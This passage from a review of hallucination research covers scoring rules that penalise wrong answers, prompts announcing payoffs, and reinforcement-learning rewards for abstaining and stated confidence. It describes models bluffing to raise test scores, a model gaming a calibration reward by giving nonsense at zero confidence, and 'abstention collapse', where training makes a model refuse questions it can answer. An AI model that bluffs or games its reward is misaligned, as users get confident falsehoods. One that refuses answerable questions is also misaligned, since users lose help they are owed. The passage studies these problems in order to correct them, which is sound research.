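Later training could teach a model to abstain, but developers choose models and methods largely by their test scores. Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong give no points for abstaining, so guessing a random birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores higher than saying "I don't know". Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, since guessing still raises its expected score when the search fails.

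Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that featured on influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know". Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

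Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error separately, but this does not measure hallucination. A model that gets every question wrong, with a stated confidence of 0% each time, has perfect calibration.

OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

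### Stating the rule in the question

Many researchers had proposed penalties for wrong answers before *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, usually without telling the model about them. The paper proposes adding an instruction to each question that gives a confidence threshold and the matching penalty. Some human exams do this, including India's JEE. The *Nature* version calls such questions open rubrics and favours stating the equivalent partial credit for abstaining, which is easier to understand.

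If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model has to choose how cautious to be without knowing the penalty, and no fixed level of caution is best for every penalty. Stating the penalty lets one model do well at all of them, by guessing when errors lose no points and abstaining more as the penalty rises. The 2025 paper calls this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

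The paper also recommends changing the scoring of established tests, because developers can ignore a separate test for hallucinations.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA with and without a stated rule that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Rule stated | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
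| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini because it abstained. The instruction removed that disadvantage, and GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. But even with its abstentions, its answers without the instruction would have scored below zero under a penalty of 1 for each error, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

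The main new experiment tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. When the error penalty stated in the question is zero, the model instead picks the better of the two answers. The table gives average scores per question without and with this check.

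| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers the accuracy of all four models when no rule is stated, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. It helps in every case when a rule is stated, partly because it is designed never to abstain when the stated penalty for errors is zero.

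The check would have been worthwhile even with a hidden penalty. When Kalai and colleagues scored the answers to the ordinary questions with a penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty also lets the model adjust to it. Telling GPT-5 about the penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the check.

The models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check.

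### Announcing payoffs without further training

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested how far a prompt alone can improve abstention. They prompted the model to give an answer with a stated confidence, and told it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right is above 70%. The prompt also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

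The researchers used PopQA, which contains many questions about little-known people and things. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess to find out whether it would have been right.

| Model | Coverage, plain question | Errors among answers, plain question | Coverage, I-CALM | Errors among answers, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% |
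| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.3% | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell from 52% to 20% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 45% to 36%. All three models were still overconfident. If every answer had at least a 70% chance of being right, at most 30% of the answers would be wrong.

Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable results. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the questions, and Llama only 0.2%. Keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence produced fewer errors than I-CALM at the same coverage for GPT-5 mini (32.3%), but more for the other two models.

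Each part of the prompt changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Without the request to state its confidence, it answered 25%, and 26% of those answers were wrong.

Announced payoffs can make models more cautious, but the models do not seem to use them to calculate when to answer. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100. The threshold for answering should then rise to 99.4%, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. They instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 in another test, where a model that maximised its points would never answer. GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the correct answers it had available, although its error rate fell to 28.5%.

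### How current models score

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses *AA-Omniscience* to test their knowledge of subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining, so the threshold for answering is 50% confidence. The company scales the total to between −100 and 100. By September 2026 it was counting the test towards its main Intelligence Index, the kind of change that Kalai and colleagues want.

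Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared in November 2025, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. In April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, and in September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In October Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads this version with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

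The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including abstentions. The rate is easy to misread because a model that abstained on everything would have a rate of 0%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model and was far from the top of the overall ranking.

Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives figures for two leading models on the original version. Argon, an earlier Gemini 4 model, was right on 51% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 15%. Astra was right on 63% and had a hallucination rate of 51%, or 54% according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. The share of questions each model got wrong can be calculated from these figures, and the same can be done for other models from their published scores.

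| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 44 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 51% | 7% | 42% | 44 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

The most accurate model is not always the most reliable. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026 but gave a wrong answer to about 86% of the questions it failed to get right. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, and its equivalent rate is about 69%, compared with 11% for Carbon.

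Developers have begun to report similar scores. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model and safety cards for Argon also report a drop in hallucinations.

The evidence on reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, is mixed. A 2025 paper on AbstentionBench, a benchmark that includes questions nobody can answer, has the subtitle "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions". But OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons, and in April 2026 a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 17%. The two OpenAI models with abstention rates of 1% and 52% on SimpleQA both use reasoning, so reasoning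 training alone does not determine how often a model abstains. Finding out whether it helps or harms on balance would require comparing the same model with and without such training, on questions with and without answers.

### Disputes over the penalty

With a penalty of 1, Argon and Astra score the same. Argon scores higher with any penalty clearly above 1, and Astra with any penalty clearly below it. The penalty therefore decides which model looks better, and the right penalty depends on the user, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, while an invented capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous. OpenAI's guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

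They reply that a stated penalty makes a test fair even if the number is arbitrary, and that testers can use several penalties. But they concede that users rarely state a threshold. A model can do well on tests that state the penalty and still misjudge how cautious to be in an ordinary conversation. A test with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure that judgement, but someone would have to estimate the harm from each possible error.

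Vague answers are also hard to score. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10% to its best guess for a birthday, 30 September, but 80% to the birthday being in autumn. With a threshold of 75%, "in autumn" is an honest and possibly useful answer, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* would count it as good behaviour. But if vague answers earn full credit, a model can avoid every penalty by saying that the birthday is on some day of the year. If they earn no more than "I don't know", the model gains nothing by naming the season. AA-Omniscience puts partial answers in a separate category and does not count them as hallucinations, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by giving incomplete answers instead of wrong ones.

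The 2025 paper calls the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defends it because it at least allows a model to abstain, unlike a division into right and wrong. It leaves phrases such as "I would guess" to later work. It also treats a biography with one false statement as wrong, although it suggests that counting the errors would be more natural.

A developer may also worry that users will prefer a system that always answers, since Argon left about 42% of the questions without a full answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that a good model can withhold doubtful answers and still guess when the user asks. They add that some users ignore warnings about low confidence, so withholding a doubtful answer may serve them better than labelling it. In their results, instructing GPT-5-mini to guess produced about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones for every 100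 questions. The researchers did not ask users whether they would want that trade.

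## Training language models with a reward for abstaining

Announcing a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt makes language models more cautious, but they don't adjust their caution well to the size of the penalty. A developer can instead build the penalty into the reward used for reinforcement learning. If abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong answer, the model should learn to abstain when it would probably be wrong. This happens in some experiments, but in others the model learns to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it can answer.

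### A reward with three levels

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models with a ternary reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They first released the method in September 2025. The usual binary reward gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score, so it encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong tests do.

The ternary reward is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1. An answer that has probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the threshold is 50%. A developer can change the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns r, answering is better when 2p − 1 is greater than r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining gives a threshold of 75%, and a reward of −0.5 gives 25%.

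### From rewards to updates

TruthRL uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of turning rewards into changes to a model. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question.
2. A grader gives each response a reward.
3. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each response's advantage.
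4. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how far the model can move in one step, and includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The mean reward is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.71.

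| Response | Number | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.71 |

The update makes both the right answer and the abstentions more probable. An abstention scores above the group mean whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones, because the mean is then below 0. The 50% threshold therefore applies within each group, and here only one attempt in six was right. Wei and colleagues describe groups that contain a right answer as discouraging abstention, and they found that abstention declined in such groups over the course of training. The example shows, however, that not every such group discourages abstention.

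With a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, the right answer would have an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven responses would each have an advantage of −0.38. Training would make the abstentions less probable, just like the errors.

### What TruthRL changed

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents that might contain the answer. The table gives averages over the four sets, before and after training.

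| Model | Documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% | 14.8% → 48.5% |
| Qwen | No | 22.7% → 18.6% | 61.4% → 12.9% | 15.9% → 68.5% |
| Llama | Yes | 37.7% → 44.4% | 54.1% → 18.8% | 8.2% → 36.8% |
| Qwen | Yes | 38.6% → 37.6% | 46.5% → 14.6% | 14.9% → 47.8% |

The share of wrong answers fell by more than 30 percentage points in every case. The share of right answers rose in only one case and fell slightly in the others, so most of the improvement came from replacing errors with abstentions.

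The same training with a binary reward produced more right answers but almost no abstentions. With documents, Llama answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly. A user would prefer this version to the one trained with the ternary reward only if the harm from a wrong answer were less than 0.27 times the benefit of a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 21%.

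The researchers also compared TruthRL with methods that train models to imitate examples instead of learning from rewards. One method, R-Tuning, samples 256 responses to each training question and teaches the model to write "I don't know" if none is right. When Qwen answered without documents, R-Tuning reduced its share of right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, which neither model was trained on, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of problems, while the TruthRL model abstained on 3% and got 85% right.

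In another experiment, the researchers varied the reward for abstaining. The figures below are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

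Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score the models with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which matches that reward. For a user whose penalty is 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best. The choice of training reward can therefore teach a model to abstain below a user's confidence threshold, at least roughly.

### How training can end in constant abstention

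The ternary reward has the right optimum, but training changes the model in small steps, each of which depends on responses sampled from the current model. These steps can lead to abstention collapse, in which the model abstains on nearly everything and stops learning.

The process starts in groups without a right answer. Suppose a group contains seven wrong answers and one abstention. The abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. These numbers would be the same if abstaining earned −0.9 instead of 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap when a group has only two different rewards. Lowering the reward for abstaining therefore does not weaken the update until that reward equals the reward for a wrong answer.

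The update may be correct for this question, since a model that fails all seven attempts should probably abstain. However, the same weights determine the model's responses to other questions, so it becomes more likely to abstain on those too. It also loses the chance to improve by attempting difficult questions.

When the model abstains in every response in a group, every reward and every advantage is 0. The group then produces no update from the reward, even if the model could have answered the question.

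In *KARL* (April 2026), Gao, Huang and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and report how it arises when the same two models train on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Before training, they sampled a group of eight responses to each question from each model. Most of the mixed groups that contained abstentions had no right answer. They then trained Llama with the ternary reward, using 64, 128 or 256 questions per update. Accuracy fell early in all three runs. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question and learned nothing more.

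### Why the penalty for moving away does not help

The penalty for moving away from the original model can fail to prevent collapse, even though the original model answers most questions. It is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (August 2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues showed why this failure can happen.

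Let a be the probability that the model attempts a question, and let m be the average score of an attempt. The expected score is then a × m. Training does not adjust a directly. It adjusts a number v that can take any value, which the model converts into a probability with the formula a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). When v changes slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

a(1 − a) × m.

The KL penalty pulls v back towards its original value v₀ with a strength of

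a(1 − a) × β × (v₀ − v),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Both expressions contain a(1 − a), which is close to 0 when the model almost always abstains. For example, suppose the penalty for an error is 3 and the model would be right 90% of the time, so that m is 0.6. The reward pushes v upwards with a strength of 0.15 when the model attempts the question half the time, but only 0.00006 when it attempts it once in 10,000 times. The pull of the KL penalty shrinks by almost as much.

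Always abstaining also adds only a small KL penalty. If the original model attempts 88% of questions and abstains on 12%, the divergence for always abstaining is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. Che and colleagues give typical values of β as 0.001 to 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.11 points per question.

Three conditions are necessary for collapse in the class of models they analyse:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
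- The decision whether to answer depends on a few adjustable numbers that all questions share.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With a penalty of 3, an attempt earns 0.6 on an easy question and −2.2 on a hard one. Answering everything averages −0.8, abstaining on everything earns 0, and answering only the easy questions averages 0.3. If a change in v affects both kinds equally, answering the hard questions loses more reward than answering the easy ones gains, so training lowers the probability of answering both. The average reward rises from −0.8 towards 0, and a developer who watches only that number will think training is going well. If each question had its own v, the model would settle close to Chow's rule and answer the easy half.

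Normalising rewards within groups causes a separate problem when the model rarely answers. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one answer. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 99. These updates therefore encourage the model to answer whenever it is right more than half the time. With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, but these updates would on average encourage it to answer a question it gets right 60% of the time.

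Some training systems discard groups of responses that all receive the same reward and sample new groups. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average effect of the reward per sampled response unchanged, so it doesn't prevent collapse.

### Collapse on questions the model can answer

A model that abstains on 90% of questions may have collapsed, or it may know little. To distinguish these cases, Che and colleagues selected 500 test questions that their model usually answered correctly. During training, they repeatedly forced the model to answer these questions to check whether it still usually got them right.

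They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on a mix of questions where answering everything would lose points. The model's first word had to signal an answer or a refusal, so they could measure the exact probability of answering. They also used an update method that does not divide by the standard deviation, which ruled out normalisation as the cause.

Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering the 500 questions fell from 100% to below 1%. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.002%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. All three training runs gave the same result. In control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the questions that the model usually got wrong and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that updates from hard questions caused the model to abstain on easy ones.

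In a single run with a model of 7 billion parameters, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered for most questions. At the end, the median across questions was 100%, but the average was 65%. A recovery this late is of little practical use, since Gao and colleagues' runs with 64 questions per update lasted only about 300 steps.

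To fix this, Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and grades the reported confidence with a Brier score, and the developer applies a threshold only after training. Because the model always reports its confidence, training can keep updating that confidence even when the model is unsure. On the same mixture of questions, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, not from its written answer, so they did not test whether a model can learn to state it in words.

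### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues give two reasons why their analysis is compatible with TruthRL's success. First, TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, so the threshold is already 50% and normalisation cannot change it. Second, the training questions may not have met the condition that answering everything loses points.

The published figures fit the second explanation. On CRAG with documents, the original Llama model was right on 48.8% of questions and wrong on 43.5%, so answering earned points on average. On NaturalQuestions, where Gao and colleagues trained, it was right on 38.7% and wrong on 55.3%. But the two studies used different questions and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. On CRAG without documents, Qwen was right on 30.6% of questions and wrong on 48.1%, and it still answered about a third of them after TruthRL training.

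A stricter threshold makes the condition for collapse easier to meet. A model that gets 60% of its training questions right gains points by answering everything when the penalty is 1, but loses points when the penalty is 3, because it would then need to get 75% right to break even. Developers who raise the penalty for high-stakes uses therefore face a greater risk of collapse than those who use the standard ternary reward.

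Che and colleagues tested one family of language models on short factual questions, with a forced choice at the first word. Nobody has yet shown the same mechanism in a model that can phrase its refusals freely.

### Rewards that depend on the model's success rate

KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one of the eight responses in a group is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. TruthRL had tried a similar idea, but it decided before training began which questions the model could answer, and this did not improve on the plain ternary reward. KARL reassesses this for every group, so the assessment can change as the model learns.

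This reward alone still favours abstention in groups without a right answer. KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a right answer produce no update. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps some abstentions in the model's responses. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward.

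The mixture matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second. When they used only KARL's reward from the start, the final model got 36.0% of questions right, compared with 42.7% for the mixture. Training on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time also failed, producing a model that abstained on 0.5% of test questions and was wrong on 51%.

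*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) makes smaller, more gradual adjustments to the incentive to abstain. It estimates the model's success rate, p̂, as the share of non-abstaining attempts in a group that are correct. The reward for abstaining is then 1 − 2p̂, which is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed, and −1 when all succeed.

Putting this reward directly into GRPO would also change the advantages of the other responses, because every advantage depends on the group's mean and standard deviation. TIAR avoids this by calculating the advantages with the ordinary ternary reward and then adding 1 − 2p̂ to those of the abstentions. The table compares the methods on the earlier group of one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, where p̂ is 1/6. The last column is for a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention.

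| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Abstention, no right answer in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Ternary reward | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 | +2.65 |
| KARL's reward | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Abstention reward of 1 − 2p̂ | +1.54 | −0.77 | +1.15 | +2.65 |
| TIAR | +2.12 | −0.71 | +1.37 | +3.65 |

TIAR preserves the advantage of the right answer, but it makes abstaining more attractive in the groups that lead to collapse. When every response is an abstention, there are no attempts from which to estimate p̂, so TIAR makes no adjustment and cannot restart learning after collapse. It can therefore refine the ternary reward only where training already works.

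TIAR's measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 CRAG questions and tested on the 31 datasets of AbstentionBench. They scored abstention by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of the 31 datasets, and average accuracy was nearly the same (72.6% compared with 72.7%). If the two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, TIAR would score higher on at least 17 datasets 36% of the time. The researchers ran each method only once, so chance could account for the difference.

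KARL's effect is larger. The table gives results on NaturalQuestions.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen | Ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | −46.3 |

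KARL produces more right answers than the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. On two models and four factual test sets, it scores higher in seven of eight comparisons when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but in only two of eight when the penalty is 3. It is a better choice for a user who wants an answer whenever the model is more likely right than wrong, but usually a worse one for a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% confident.

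### Difficulty and the user's threshold

A user's confidence threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, not on how hard the question is for the model. A doctor who needs 90% confidence in a dose needs it for both common and rare drugs. With a fixed reward for abstaining, the model already abstains more on hard questions because its answers to them are less likely to be right. If the reward also depends on difficulty, the threshold itself may change.

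KARL's reward makes a model's caution depend on the group size, which is the number of responses sampled per question. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a question and attempts it in seven responses of a group of eight. If it abstains in the eighth, it earns +1 if all seven attempts are wrong, which has an 8% chance, and −1 otherwise. Abstaining therefore earns −0.84 on average, compared with −0.40 for answering, so the reward favours an answer that is wrong 70% of the time. Ignoring normalisation, answering under these conditions earns more than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above about 20% with groups of eight, 32% with groups of four and 13% with groups of 16. Developers choose the group size mainly to balance reliable estimates against the computation required, so it should not also determine how cautious the model is. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the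 model abstained on 57% of questions with groups of four and 41% with groups of eight, as this calculation would suggest, but on 42% with groups of 16.

TIAR keeps the threshold at 50%, because the expected rewards for abstaining (1 − 2p) and answering (2p − 1) are equal when p, the probability of a correct answer, is one half. The expected reward for answering already depends on p under the ternary reward, although Pan and colleagues object that this reward treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method changes how strongly the model learns from easy and hard questions but doesn't change which ones it should answer.

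TIAR differs from a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues in which the user specifies a threshold t and abstaining earns 2t − 1. Under that reward, answering is better exactly when p, the probability of a correct answer, is above t. A developer could combine the two ideas by adding an adjustment to this reward that is positive when the estimated success rate is below t, 0 when it equals t, and negative when it is above t. TIAR's own adjustment changes sign at 50%.

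### Abstaining partway through an answer

A model's chance of being right can also change while it works on a single problem. It may begin a long mathematical solution well and then make a mistake it cannot recover from. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model abstain at any point, which also saves the computation needed to finish the solution.

In this framework, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns r. As the model writes, a small additional network uses the model's internal state to estimate V, the probability that the final answer will be correct. The model stops and abstains as soon as V falls below r, so r is the confidence threshold. The paper states that a lower r makes the remaining answers more accurate, but its rule should have the opposite effect, because a lower r lets the model finish less promising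 solutions.

The researchers train only the additional network, using solutions that a checker has marked right or wrong. The language model does not learn to abstain, so abstention collapse cannot occur. Like the confidence report, this method separates estimating the chance of being right from deciding when to answer.

If the estimates are accurate, the rule never earns less on average than finishing every solution, but it can stop too early. Suppose r is 0.40 and V is 0.35, and the next line will show whether the solution works. Stopping now earns 0.40. Writing one more line and then stopping only if the solution has failed earns 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.40, or 0.61 on average. Davidov and colleagues include this loss in their comparison with methods that decide at one fixed point. They show that the loss disappears if solutions with a low V never recover before that point.

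The researchers tested the rule with two models, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems. Phi-3 got 16% of the problems right when it answered all of them. When the threshold was set so that it abstained on 90% of problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other abstention methods. For every 1,000 problems, it then gave 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, instead of 160 right and 840 wrong. Qwen2.5 got 43% right when it answered everything and 91% of the problems it answered at the same abstention rate, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

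A method that decides from the question alone whether to abstain saves more computation than stopping partway, because it writes nothing when it abstains. Stopping partway achieved 63% to 86% of that saving at an abstention rate of 10%, and 92% to 95% at a rate of 90%.

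## Training language models to state confidence and choosing the threshold later

Che and colleagues avoided abstention collapse by reading the model's confidence from its internal state and choosing a threshold only after training. A developer can instead train a model to write its confidence next to its answer, for example "Canberra, 85%". A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, used as the only reward, favours honest confidence but also rewards the model for giving wrong answers.

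### Why scoring confidence alone fails

A language model chooses the answer that its confidence describes, whereas a weather forecaster cannot change whether it rains. The model can therefore get a better Brier score, where lower is better, by giving a worse answer. Let p be the probability that the chosen answer is right. If the model states p as its confidence, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a best guess with a 60% chance of being right. If it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, it gets 0, the best possible score.

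Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a reward for correctness. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is y − (s − y)², and its expected value is

p − p(1 − p) − (p − s)² = p² − (p − s)².

For any given answer, the model maximizes its average score by stating s = p, which removes the last term. The average score is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

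| Answer, with honest confidence | p | Expected reward, Brier score alone | Expected reward, correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Second-best guess | 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Deliberate nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the Brier score alone reverses the order of the three answers. Damani and colleagues point out that two earlier methods, from 2024 and 2025, rewarded only calibration, and warn that larger models in particular might exploit this.

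### How much weight correctness needs

The repair depends on the weights of the two terms. With a weight of w on correctness and λ on the Brier score, an honest answer earns

wp − λp(1 − p) = (w − λ)p + λp².

If w is at least λ, the expected reward never falls as p rises. If w is smaller than λ, the expected reward drops below 0 as p rises from 0 and returns to 0 only at p = 1 − w/λ. With w = 1 and λ = 2, for example, a nonsense answer given with zero confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

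With the logarithmic score at any weight, a fixed reward for correctness cannot always offset the penalty for a right answer, because the penalty at stated confidence s is proportional to −ln s, which grows without limit as s approaches 0. If correctness and the score both have a weight of 1, an attempt with honestly stated confidence has a negative expected reward when p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for proper scores: at any stated confidence, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most the reward for correctness. For the Brier score with weight λ, this difference is λ(1 − 2s), which is never more than λ. For the logarithmic score, it has no maximum unless the developer keeps the stated confidence away from 0.

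### Results of training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained the pretrained base version of Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question, without dividing by the standard deviation and without a KL penalty.

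One model trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the needed paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model had to notice when information was missing. Another model trained on 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection, all with numerical answers.

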